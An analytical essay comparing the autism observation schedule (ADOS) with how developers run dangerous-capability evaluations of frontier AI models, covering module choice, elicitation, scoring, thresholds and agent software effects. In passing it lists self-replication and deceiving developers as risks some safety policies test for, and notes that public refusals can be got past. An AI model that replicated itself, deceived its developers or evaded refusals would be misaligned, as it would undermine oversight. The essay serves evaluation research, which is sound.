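# Fixed test batteries with cut-off scores for frontier AI models: what the autism observation schedule (ADOS) shows about evaluator discretion

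## The ADOS, tests for dangerous AI capabilities, and where judgement enters each

The Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS) is a standardised test that clinicians use when assessing someone for autism. A trained examiner takes the person through a set of planned activities, scores the behaviour they see, and compares a total with a cut-off that researchers worked out from people whose diagnoses they already knew. Developers of frontier AI models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could give substantial help towards severe harm, such as a biological attack or a break-in to critical computer systems. No standard battery of such tests exists, and developers mostly write the decisive thresholds in words, so much depends on the testers' judgement. Would a fixed battery with researched cut-offs, built roughly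 the way the ADOS was, leave less to that judgement? The comparison is only between methods of measurement, since autism and dangerous AI capabilities are unrelated.

Companies already restrict and delay models on the basis of these tests. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a large increase in capabilities, and gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. In September, *Path to Astra* (2026) placed OpenAI's model Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach it. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the protections, and then judged them good enough. It had also chosen the benchmarks, built one of them, and decided what the results meant.

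Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But no standard exists for a rigorous audit, as Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, so auditors will have to bring their own method or devise one.

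### How the ADOS works

Catherine Lord, Michael Rutter and colleagues published the first version of the ADOS in 1989, when many instruments for diagnosing autism lacked standard criteria. Lord and colleagues reorganised it into modules in *The autism diagnostic observation schedule-generic* (2000), and a second edition, the ADOS-2, followed in 2012. The test is semi-structured. The manual sets the activities, but the examiner plays and talks with the person without a script.

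The examiner first chooses a module, a version of the test with tasks suited to a given age and level of spoken language. *Hot and Cool Executive Function in Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder* lists the five modules of the ADOS-2. The Toddler Module and Module 1 are for children who do not consistently speak in phrases, and Module 2 is for those who do but are not yet fluent. Module 3 is for fluent children and adolescents, and Module 4 is for fluent older adolescents and adults. A fluent eight-year-old would therefore get Module 3.

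The examiner then runs the activities, which take 40 to 60 minutes according to *Predictive model using autism diagnostic observation schedule, second edition for differential diagnosis*. The child might work on a construction task, tell a story from a book, and talk about friends. Each activity contains presses, which are planned occasions for the child to show a certain social behaviour. In the storytelling task, how the child tells the story to someone matters more than the story itself.

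In Module 3, the examiner then codes 29 items, each covering one kind of behaviour. *Subdimensions of social‐communication behavior in autism* gives the wording of the codes. A 0 means no sign of abnormality of the kind specified, a 1 means something mildly unusual or less clear, and a 2 means "definitely abnormal in the way specified". The examiner gives a 3 if the behaviour interferes with the assessment, or if there is too little of it to judge its quality. Codes of 7 and 8 are for behaviour that does not fit the scale.

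The last step is arithmetic. Only some items count towards the algorithm total. *Is the Combination of ADOS and ADI-R Necessary to Classify ASD?* describes a version that uses 11 items in Modules 3 and 4, chosen because they had proved the most diagnostically relevant. In the ADOS-2, the examiner adds up the scores for two groups of items, one for social affect and one for restricted and repetitive behaviour, and compares the sum with two cut-offs. *Diagnostic validity of Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule, second edition (K-ADOS-2)* explains that passing the higher cut-off gives a classification of "autism" and passing only the lower one gives "autism spectrum". The Toddler Module gives a range of concern instead of a classification.

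Lord and colleagues based the 2000 version on data from 223 children and adults. Some had a diagnosis of autism, some had a diagnosis in a neighbouring category then in use (pervasive developmental disorder not otherwise specified), and some had conditions outside the spectrum. Within each module, these groups had equivalent levels of spoken language, so differences in scores could not simply reflect differences in language level. The researchers turned written diagnostic criteria into combinations of items, then used ROC curves, which plot the share of true cases each possible cut-off catches against the share of non-cases it wrongly flags. Their cut-offs separated autism very well from non-spectrum conditions, but only moderately well from the neighbouring category.

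Clinicians diagnose autism from all the information they have, so a total above the cut-off is not itself a diagnosis. Researchers check the cut-offs against the judgement of experienced clinicians, known as the best-estimate clinical diagnosis, so the cut-offs themselves depend on expert judgement.

### How developers test a model

In 2026, dangerous-capability evaluations usually begin inside the company that built the model, with hired specialists and sometimes an outside body taking part. Anthropic reported that tests of Claude Mythos 5 by METR, an independent evaluator, supported the company's own view of how far the model could automate AI research. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra, according to Notebookcheck.

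Developers mostly agree on the main harms to test for, but agree less on the rest. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies. The three most common concerns are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Some policies add a model's ability to copy itself across servers and earn enough to fund itself, to persuade people on a large scale, or to deceive its developers. Cohere's list is quite different and includes malware and discriminatory outputs.

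Four kinds of test do most of the work. Anthropic used all of them on Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and gave the results in the model's system card, the report that a developer issues alongside a model:

- Question sets. On a virology test with images, the model scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts.
- Agent tasks, in which the model works through a long job with tools. On two that covered the planning needed to acquire a pathogen, it scored 0.81 and 0.87 out of 1.
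- Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model and rate what they get. The scale ran from 0, nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2.
- Exercises with human participants. Five biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Independent graders could not reliably tell the work of plant-disease specialists from that of general microbiologists.

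Every team in that last exercise could use the model, so the exercise compared specialists with generalists and did not directly measure how much the model helped. An uplift trial measures that by giving one group access to the model and another group none.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report on industry practice, says that among tests for dangerous capabilities, automated question sets are quick but often give a partial view, while red-teaming and human trials take longer and bear more directly on real risk. It describes three ways of arguing from results to a conclusion, and the developer chooses which to use. The developer can show that a new model is weaker than one it has already released safely. It can test for a particular skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts think attackers need to succeed. Or it can have people attempt a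 simulated version of the attack, with and without the model, and compare how far they get.

After testing a model, the developer decides what to do using its safety framework, a document that sets out which abilities would require which precautions. The central element is the capability threshold, a level of ability, usually described in words, at which stronger safeguards are required. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches "High" in a domain needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI classifies models separately in each domain. It treated its GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but not in AI self-improvement.

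Nine of the twelve policies in METR's comparison contain capability thresholds. The law has begun to require thresholds too, but it lets developers decide where to set them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories for risk tiers that are "measurable".

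### Six points of discretion

Evaluator discretion is the freedom of the people who run a test to make choices that could change its result or the decision based on it. It enters at six points: the choice of tasks, their administration, the scoring, the cut-off, the final decision, and any later revision of the test.

An ADOS examiner chooses one of five modules, which determines most of the activities, whereas an AI developer chooses the individual tasks. Anthropic may leave out costly human trials for a model that does not push the frontier, reasoning that they are unlikely to change the assessment. Its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), admits that the company "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

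Administration covers everything between choosing a task and having something to score. In the ADOS, it consists largely of how the examiner handles the session, which strict training requirements are meant to keep uniform. For a model, it is mainly elicitation, the effort to bring out the model's full ability through prompts, tools, training or computing budget. Anthropic's red-teamers generally worked with an earlier snapshot of Mythos 5.1 that lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests, since refusals would have hidden what it could do. In a passage that METR quotes, OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability. Readers can't tell from a low score alone whether the model was weak or the evaluators made too little effort to elicit its ability.

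Scoring looks more similar in the two fields, because in both a person often has to match something complicated to a short written description. Anthropic's red-teamers had a written rubric but still disagreed. Two of the chemists rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0.

The ADOS and current practice with models probably differ most at the cut-off. An ADOS cut-off is a number. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity refers to working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", so someone has to judge how many systems are enough. Microsoft deliberately keeps its thresholds qualitative to allow flexibility. Some developers do use numbers, but these tend to be less decisive than they seem. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on its long virology tasks as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored above that on both, and the company concluded only that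 the model "may cross" the threshold for help with known weapons. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether any model crosses that threshold, and applies the safeguards as a precaution. xAI has a firmer cut-off, quoted by METR, which requires the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. However, this measures the model's willingness to answer, so a model that knows a great deal could still pass.

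Someone must then decide how to act on the score. At OpenAI, the chief executive or their nominee makes the final decision after advice from an internal safety group. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and the board must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that company's April 2026 revision, finds that it also relies on internal judgement, with little outside accountability. A clinician has similar discretion when weighing an ADOS total against everything else in the file, though the decision concerns one person's diagnosis.

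Finally, someone decides when to change the test itself. The second edition of the ADOS came twelve years after the modular version. Anthropic's policy has gone through five versions in 2026 alone, and OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment evaluations for Astra after publishing the system card. Even a small change to a test can affect which model scores higher. On the old version of Anthropic's virology question set, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59. On the version updated for newer models, Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55. Anthropic does not regard the differences as meaningful, which is reasonable for gaps this small, but a different model would have exceeded a strict cut-off of 0.57 on each version.

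### Judgement worth keeping, noise and self-interest

Some of this discretion is useful. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to design DNA fragments that get past gene-synthesis companies' screening. Anthropic has come to doubt the test because its automatic marking can reject approaches that might work and pass designs that would not function. It takes a biologist to notice these errors, and a rule against departing from the battery would have kept the misleading score in use.

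The split among the chemists is harder to interpret. Each expert rated a scenario they had developed with the model, so the third chemist may have had a worse session, asked harder questions, or read the rubric more strictly. The ratings do not distinguish between these explanations. Unexplained variation like this is noise for the purposes of the decision, even when experts produce it.

Self-interest could also affect these judgements. A developer benefits from finding that its model falls below a threshold, since finding that it falls above can delay a release, as happened with Astra. This does not show that any particular choice was bad. Anthropic intends to drop the DNA test, but it is giving up a reassuring result, because Mythos 5.1 did poorly, meeting all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten. OpenAI built its new cybersecurity benchmark after Astra scored 100% on an older one whose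 problems the model might have seen in training, and then reached the conclusion that meant more work for the company. Still, a company could give the same sort of explanation for retiring an inconvenient test, and outsiders would have little evidence for judging it. Most frontier developers publish their methods in some form, but *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examines what they leave out.

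In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's evaluations for novel weapons and automated research have drifted into "largely vibe checks", because models keep reaching the top of the formal tests. This seems a little harsh, since the process has rubrics and independent graders. But no rule determines the verdict from the graders' ratings, and Anthropic itself called its finding that Mythos 5 fell short of the novel-weapons threshold "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

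A fixed battery should reduce the noise and make self-interested choices easier to spot. It would also hinder a biologist who can see that a test no longer measures anything useful. Whether a fixed battery is worth using depends on how large each effect is.

### Terms for judging a test

A test is reliable if it gives consistent results. ADOS scoring is reliable between raters if two examiners give the same codes after watching the same recorded session, and the test is reliable over time if a child gets much the same total when retested a few weeks later.

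Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond what chance would produce, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If two people each mark five of a hundred model answers as dangerous, choosing at random, they will agree on about ninety of the hundred because both called nearly everything safe, but kappa will be close to 0.

A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Software that gives the same DNA design the same score every time is perfectly reliable, but the score is not a valid measure of danger if high-scoring designs would do nothing in a living cell.

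Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears. If 50 children are autistic by best-estimate diagnosis and the test flags 45 of them, its sensitivity is 90%. If another 50 are not autistic and the test clears 40, its specificity is 80%. Lowering the cut-off usually raises sensitivity and lowers specificity.

Both figures can be calculated only if the right answer is known from a source other than the test, and for the ADOS clinicians provide it. Nobody has large groups of AI models already known to be capable or incapable of enabling a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes even its estimates of harm from weapons scenarios as highly uncertain, because historical and empirical data are lacking.

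## Choosing tasks that fit the subject

An ADOS examiner chooses a module based mostly on the person's spoken language. Models have no developmental level, so to choose tasks in a similar way, a battery for them would need a rule that selects tests based on some other measurable property of the model.

### How an examiner picks a module

Expressive language, meaning what a person says rather than understands, comes first. *Motor Skills as Moderators of Core Symptoms in Autism Spectrum Disorders* gives working definitions. A child has phrase speech if they consistently and spontaneously produce meaningful three-word combinations, sometimes with a verb, such as "want more juice". Phrases echoed from someone else don't count. A fluent child flexibly uses sentences with several logically linked clauses, such as "we couldn't go because Grandma was ill", and can talk about things that are not present.

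Age then narrows the choice of module. Module 1 starts at 31 months, according to *Beyond challenging behaviors, sleep maintenance problems in autistic youth*, and the Toddler Module covers younger children. Module 2 has no age limit. *Subdimensions of social‐communication behavior in autism* adds another criterion, whether the materials are appropriate. This gives the examiner some discretion with fluent teenagers, who may find the toys in Module 3 childish.

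The module must fit the child's language level because many tasks depend on speech. Suppose an examiner asks a child who speaks only in single words to tell a story from a book. If the child says almost nothing, the examiner cannot tell whether the child has little interest in sharing the story or lacks the words. A module that is too easy can also mislead, because a fluent ten-year-old may get through simple play without trouble and still have difficulties that would appear in a conversation about friends.

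Klein-Tasman, Risi and Lord (2007), in *Effect of Language and Task Demands on the Diagnostic Effectiveness*, measured how much the choice of module matters by giving the same people two modules. In one group, 74 participants took Modules 1 and 2 in a single session. The classification stayed the same for 51 of them, while 17 were classified as more impaired on Module 2 and 6 as more impaired on Module 1. In the other group, 64 participants took Modules 2 and 3. The classification stayed the same for 39, and 24 of the other 25 were classified as more impaired on Module 3. The harder module tended to make people look more impaired, as the researchers had expected.

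Everyone in the study had a diagnosis of autism or of the neighbouring category then in use, so it does not show how often a module that is too hard would wrongly flag a child who is not autistic. But changing the module altered the classification of roughly a third of the participants, a large share for a step that looks like preparation. Klein-Tasman and colleagues concluded that clinical judgement is important in choosing the right module. In *Spoken language outcome measures for treatment studies in Down syndrome*, two participants received the wrong module, and the researchers counted their ADOS data as missing.

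Even a suitable module can be too easy or too hard for some people who take it. A test has a ceiling effect if many people score near the top, and a floor effect if many score near the bottom. In either case, the scores no longer distinguish those people from one another. In *The Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule*, Gotham, Risi and colleagues (2007) listed both effects among their concerns about the original algorithm totals. The revised algorithms share more items across modules, which makes the totals easier to compare.

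### Comparing results across modules

A raw total of 12 on Module 1 and a raw total of 12 on Module 3 come from different tasks and partly different items, so examiners make them comparable by converting each to a score from 1 to 10, called a comparison score or, among researchers, a calibrated severity score. The conversion tables come from a large sample of autistic children. Researchers grouped the children by age and language level, then worked out how high each raw total ranked within each group. As an invented example, if high totals were more common among children with no words, a total of 15 might convert to a 6 for a child with no words and to an 8 for a fluent child. *Evaluating Sex and Age Differences in ADI-R and ADOS Scores* used these scores to compare 1,420 people across Europe, of whom 858 had taken Module 1 and 88 had taken Module 4.

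A score like the ADOS comparison score would not work for AI models. That score rates people relative to others of similar age and language level, to remove the effect of language level from the result as far as possible. A test for dangerous capabilities should let general ability affect the result, because working instructions for making a pathogen are just as dangerous when they come from a model that is weak for its generation. Like the ADOS, though, a test for AI models needs to avoid floors and ceilings.

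A mismatch also has different consequences for AI models. An ADOS module that is too hard makes a person more likely to score above the autism cut-off, whereas a capability test that is too hard makes a model look harmless. A developer that ran only tests too hard for any current model could report accurate but uninformative scores near zero. A test that is too easy at least errs towards caution. For example, nobody could take Astra's score of 100% on an old cybersecurity benchmark as reassuring.

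### What could replace language level

The simplest way to divide a battery into modules is by risk domain. The battery could have one module for biology, one for cybersecurity and one for automated AI research, and every frontier model would have to take all three. Developers could then no longer choose which harms to test for. But the domain doesn't determine how hard the tasks are. A cybersecurity module could contain anything from a first-year student exercise to an attack on a hardened network.

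A test can also measure something other than what its label says. *BenchMIRT*, a method from the research institute Ai2, estimates which abilities a benchmark depends on, question by question. Ai2 applied it to the results of 100 language models on 16 benchmarks, with more than 34,000 questions, without using information about what each benchmark was for. The analysis produced two dimensions, safety and general reasoning. Ai2's safety suite included WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. WMDP scores followed general reasoning more closely than safety, and stronger reasoners scored lower, because the scoring rewards a model for either refusing or failing to supply the knowledge. A model that lacks the knowledge can therefore get the same score as one that withholds it. A similar ambiguity arises with the child who says nothing about the storybook.

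General capability is a second candidate, and Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is the obvious way to measure it. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale, drawing on item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational and psychological testing. An average would not work because models have not all been run on the same benchmarks, and a score of 60% on a hard one may indicate more capability than 90% on an easy one.

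The simplest version gives each test-taker one number for ability and each task one number for difficulty. The chance of success, p, depends only on the gap between them:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. If ability is two units higher, the chance is 88%, and if it is two units lower, 12%. The abilities and difficulties are unknown at the start, so a computer finds the set of values that best fits all the recorded successes and failures at once.

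Tests that share some test-takers then end up on one scale. Suppose an old model solves half the tasks in test Y and a new model solves 88% of them. The new model is about two units stronger. If it also solves half the tasks in test Z, the tasks in Z are about two units harder than those in Y, even though the old model never attempted them. The index now uses a Bayesian version of its statistical model. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says this version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. A routing rule would need those estimates because a model near the boundary between two modules could belong in either.

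A general index can hide differences between abilities because it averages over them. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. A rule that used the overall score could therefore assign Astra a harder programming module than Fable 5.1, when Fable 5.1 should get the harder one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. A rise in the index may therefore be little evidence of progress in other subjects, such as laboratory biology.

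A score on the scale also doesn't show what a model can do. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### Task length as a measure of difficulty

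The third candidate, the time a skilled person needs for a task, does have a meaning outside the test. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. GPT-4's was about 4 minutes. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not the time the model takes, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

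The great advantage for test designers is that they can measure how long a task takes people before any model has tried it. METR has already had to match difficulty to the test-taker in this way. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) reports that the tasks behind its original calculation had mostly taken people eight hours or less. By May, METR was warning of a ceiling effect, with horizons above 16 hours unreliable on its existing tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that METR estimated would take people far longer.

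The time a task takes humans is an uneven guide to its difficulty for a model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used item response theory to estimate task difficulty from METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, then compared it with human time. The two correlated well over the whole range, but between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A battery with a 5-minute module and a 25-minute module would have two modules of nearly the same difficulty.

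Individual tasks also vary a great deal around the trend. METR found that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Outside software, human time can be a poor predictor of AI success. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work that found this for video understanding and for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

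The human times are uncertain. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid measurements and used an expert's figure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for this uncertainty barely changed how fast horizons double, but that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large is tolerable for charting progress, but it could put a model in the wrong module if a rule assigns one module at 8 hours and another at 16. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that better measurements, with two people attempting each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, would take over 3,200 hours and could easily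 cost more than a million dollars.

Some tasks can't be handled this way at all. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best recent models reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A task like this may take a person a day, but a time horizon measured on checkable programming tasks would poorly predict how a model does on it.

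It is probably best to use all three candidates, each for a different purpose. The risk domain would determine the subject matter. Within each domain, evaluators would rank tasks by difficulty using the results of earlier models, and would provisionally place tasks that no model has yet solved by how long they take humans. Evaluators could use the general index to choose a starting point, but should not use it to decide which tests a model takes.

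### Uneven abilities

Children's spoken language develops in a roughly known order. A child who uses sentences with several clauses can almost always manage three-word phrases too, so an examiner can learn a lot from a few minutes of conversation. Model abilities are much less orderly. METR calls them "jagged" compared with human abilities, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If success on hard tasks does not imply success on easier ones, a model may have no overall level that an examiner could use to choose a module.

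A defender of routing can reply that adaptive testing needs no theory of development. An adaptive test gives a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer, until it finds the level where the test-taker succeeds about half the time. This only requires knowing in advance how hard each question is. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has a scale with equal units, but routing doesn't need one, because it only requires knowing whether a model falls above or below a threshold.

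This reply seems right but incomplete, because calibrated difficulties mean little unless questions that are hard for one model are generally hard for others. Within a narrow domain that may be roughly true. Nguyen and Fithian made better predictions than METR's standard method by using a single ability for each AI system and a single difficulty for each task. However, they assumed without testing that these two numbers were enough. They also found that repeated attempts by the same system at the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected under the standard method. They attribute part of this difference to interactions between particular systems and tasks that the two numbers don't capture.

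Tasks for the newest models are also hard to calibrate, because test designers learn how hard a task is by watching some models succeed and others fail. If every model has failed a task, designers know only that it is too hard for those models, and such tasks matter most for testing the next frontier model. Designers can estimate difficulty from the time humans take instead, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect longer tasks to follow the same pattern as shorter ones. ADOS designers rarely have this problem, because they can try out Module 4 on plenty of fluent adults.

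### Routing one model

Suppose a cybersecurity battery has an easy, a middle and a hard module. Its entry test has thirty tasks, ten at each of three difficulties. Earlier models' results place these difficulties at 0, 2 and 4 on the scale described above. A model with an estimated ability below 1 takes the easy module, one between 1 and 3 takes the middle module, and one above 3 takes the hard module. Two models, A and B, each solve 24 of the thirty tasks, so the simple formula gives both an estimated ability of about 4.1.

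| Difficulty of entry tasks | Expected successes at ability 4.1 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.8 of 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 8.9 of 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 4 | 5.2 of 10 | 5 | 8 |

Model A is easy to place because its results match the prediction closely and its estimated ability, with a standard error of about 0.5, is comfortably above the boundary at 3. It takes the hard module, where it has about a 52% chance of solving a task of difficulty 4 and a 13% chance of solving one of difficulty 6. It would have solved nearly everything in the easy module. A task of difficulty 4 gives about fifteen times as much information about this model's ability as a task of difficulty 0, by the usual statistical measure, p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of solving the task.

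Model B has the same total, but it failed at least two of the ten easiest tasks, which a model of ability 4.1 would do only about 1% of the time. It also did better than expected on the hardest tasks. It may have an uneven set of skills, or it may have seen some of the hard tasks in training. Either way, a single number does not describe it well. The battery could add a second rule that any model whose results differ from the prediction by more than a set amount takes all three modules.

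These rules remove some discretion that developers now have. A developer could not leave out the hard module or swap its tasks after seeing the entry results. Anthropic currently decides whether a model advances the frontier enough to justify a costly human trial. Under a routing rule, it would have to run the trial if the model scored above a published cut-off.

People would still have to write the tasks, choose which models to calibrate them on, and set the boundaries. But they would do this before anyone knew how a particular model would score, and outsiders could inspect their choices. Evaluators could still lower a model's entry score by making little effort to bring out its ability, which could send it to a module that was too easy. It would help to move any model that scores above, say, 80% on one module up to the next, but this rule would fail if the evaluators made as little effort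 on the module as on the entry test.

A battery might not need routing for automated tests. An examiner cannot put a child through every module, and in the Down syndrome study one participant became too tired to finish even one. Fatigue does not limit how many tests a model can take. METR runs each task six times, for a total of about a thousand runs. These would take around a day if nothing broke, but the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks. A developer could run all the automated modules on every new model and keep routing for expert red-teaming and human trials, where each additional test takes specialists' time.

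## Running the tasks the same way each time

Two examiners can give the same tasks and still run different tests if one helps more than the other. To limit this, ADOS examiners follow a script for part of the session and are trained to handle the rest the same way. Evaluators of AI models have more settings to control and a good reason to help the model as much as they can.

### Two presses, step by step

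In the storytelling task, the examiner and the participant look at a picture book together. Chojnicka and Wawer (2020), in *Social language in autism spectrum disorder*, gave the task to 25 autistic people and 25 people without autism, using a book in which frogs float into a town on lily pads. The examiner begins with a set introduction, explaining that it is Tuesday evening and that a turtle on a log has seen something, and asks, "Can you tell me the story as we go along?" The participant then takes over. If they say nothing, the examiner may say "I wonder what happens next", but no more than twice. The examiner can chat to maintain rapport but should not name the characters' emotions, because a child who repeats that the turtle looks frightened has shown much less than one who says so unprompted.

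The toothbrushing task uses no materials, so the child has to get the routine across with gestures and words. Almeida, Lamb and Weisblatt (2018), in *Effects of Delay, Question Type, and Socioemotional Support on Episodic Memory Retrieval*, describe how the examiner draws a sink, taps, a toothbrush, toothpaste and a cup on the table with a finger, then asks the child to show and tell how they brush their teeth, starting from the moment they come into the bathroom.

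Other parts of the session are much freer. The conversation task can start at any point, usually when the child mentions something and the examiner asks for more, according to *Evidence of embodied social competence during conversation in high functioning children*. The child mostly leads, and may talk about a favourite video game or a holiday. *Evaluating atypical language in autism using automated language measures* notes that examiners generally follow the set order of Module 3's 14 tasks but can change it if they see a clinical reason.

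*Autism diagnostic observation schedule* (1989), the paper that introduced the test, describes "structured and semistructured presses for interaction". In a press, the examiner controls the occasion and leaves the response to the child. *The reach-to-grasp movement in infants later diagnosed with autism spectrum disorder* gives a simple example from a related scale for infants, in which the assessor looks at the baby and smiles, hoping for a smile back. An examiner following a complete script couldn't respond to what the child says, and so couldn't see how the child keeps a conversation going. Without any script, one child might get a dozen chances to share something and another only two.

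The set-up also affects what the test can detect. Chojnicka and Wawer asked the same participants to describe a picture of a holiday resort. The people without autism used more positive words than the autistic people when telling the story, but the researchers found no such difference for the picture. With only 25 people in each group, they could have missed a modest difference. Still, an examiner who replaced the book with the picture because both are language tasks might lose useful information.

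### Training people to run the session

Examiners learn the administration rules in an introductory course of about two days, with lectures, demonstrations and scoring practice. The University of California, San Francisco, which runs such courses, warns that attendance alone does not ensure competent use. Researchers must also demonstrate standard administration in three sessions with the Toddler Module, Module 1 or Module 2, and in three with Module 3 or 4, and meet separate requirements for scoring.

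UCSF does not require this second stage for clinicians who use the test only in clinical work, and a set of training videos can replace the introductory course. So the strictest check on how people run the ADOS applies to research, and ordinary clinics may well run it less uniformly than published studies suggest.

Examiners can run the tasks in nearly the same way each time, though. Almeida and colleagues report that their examiners gave 59 children the same instructions and materials in the same order, and that all the sessions lasted between 40 and 53 minutes. But even examiners trained to the research standard differ in how much they help. *Linguistic markers of autism in girls*, which used recordings from a children's hospital in Philadelphia, excluded sessions in which the clinician had first described a picture to show the child how to tell the story. A smaller difference between the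 two studies of the storybook task is that Almeida's examiners told the child that they would take a turn at telling the story, while Chojnicka and Wawer's did not take turns.

### The settings of a model test

An evaluator testing a model makes most of the corresponding choices in software. At least seven settings matter:

- The prompt, meaning the wording of the task and any worked examples that come with it.
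- The tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code.
- The agent software, also called a scaffold or harness. It passes the model's commands to the tools, returns the results, shortens the record of past steps as it grows, and decides when to stop.
- The budget of time and tokens. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.
- The number of attempts, and whether one success is enough.
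- The treatment of refusals. An evaluator can count a refusal as a failure, reword the request, or leave the question out.
- The version of the model, which may have the safeguards that the public will meet or have most of them removed.

Developers have no shared rule, like the ADOS limit of two prompts, for these settings. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* says that wording alone can make a large difference, and recommends several differently worded prompts for each task. It also recommends testing both the underlying model and the complete product with its safeguards, because they behave differently. The Forum's later report on capability assessments recommends testing "low-refusal models", like the snapshot that Anthropic's red-teamers used, because even people with modest resources may get past a public model's refusals.

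Allowing more attempts can substantially raise a model's chance of solving a task. A model with a 5% chance of success on each try has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. The real gain is usually smaller, since Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs at the same task mostly all succeed or all fail. Whether one success in 20 should count depends on the threat. A hacker can see at once which attempt broke into the system, but a novice with 20 laboratory protocols, one of them correct, may be unable to tell which it is.

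### How far agent software moves scores

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects cases in which the same model scored differently under different agent software. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, its developer's own agent software. On a smaller programming benchmark, one group reported differences of up to nearly 48 percentage points for a single model.

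Some of these differences are probably due to chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models under four scaffolds on the same 15 customer-service tasks, changing nothing else. The largest change for any model was four of the 15 tasks (0.267). But each model tried each task only once per scaffold, and the paper puts the noise from a single trial at two tasks (0.133). It therefore presents the results as estimates and draws no firm conclusion from them.

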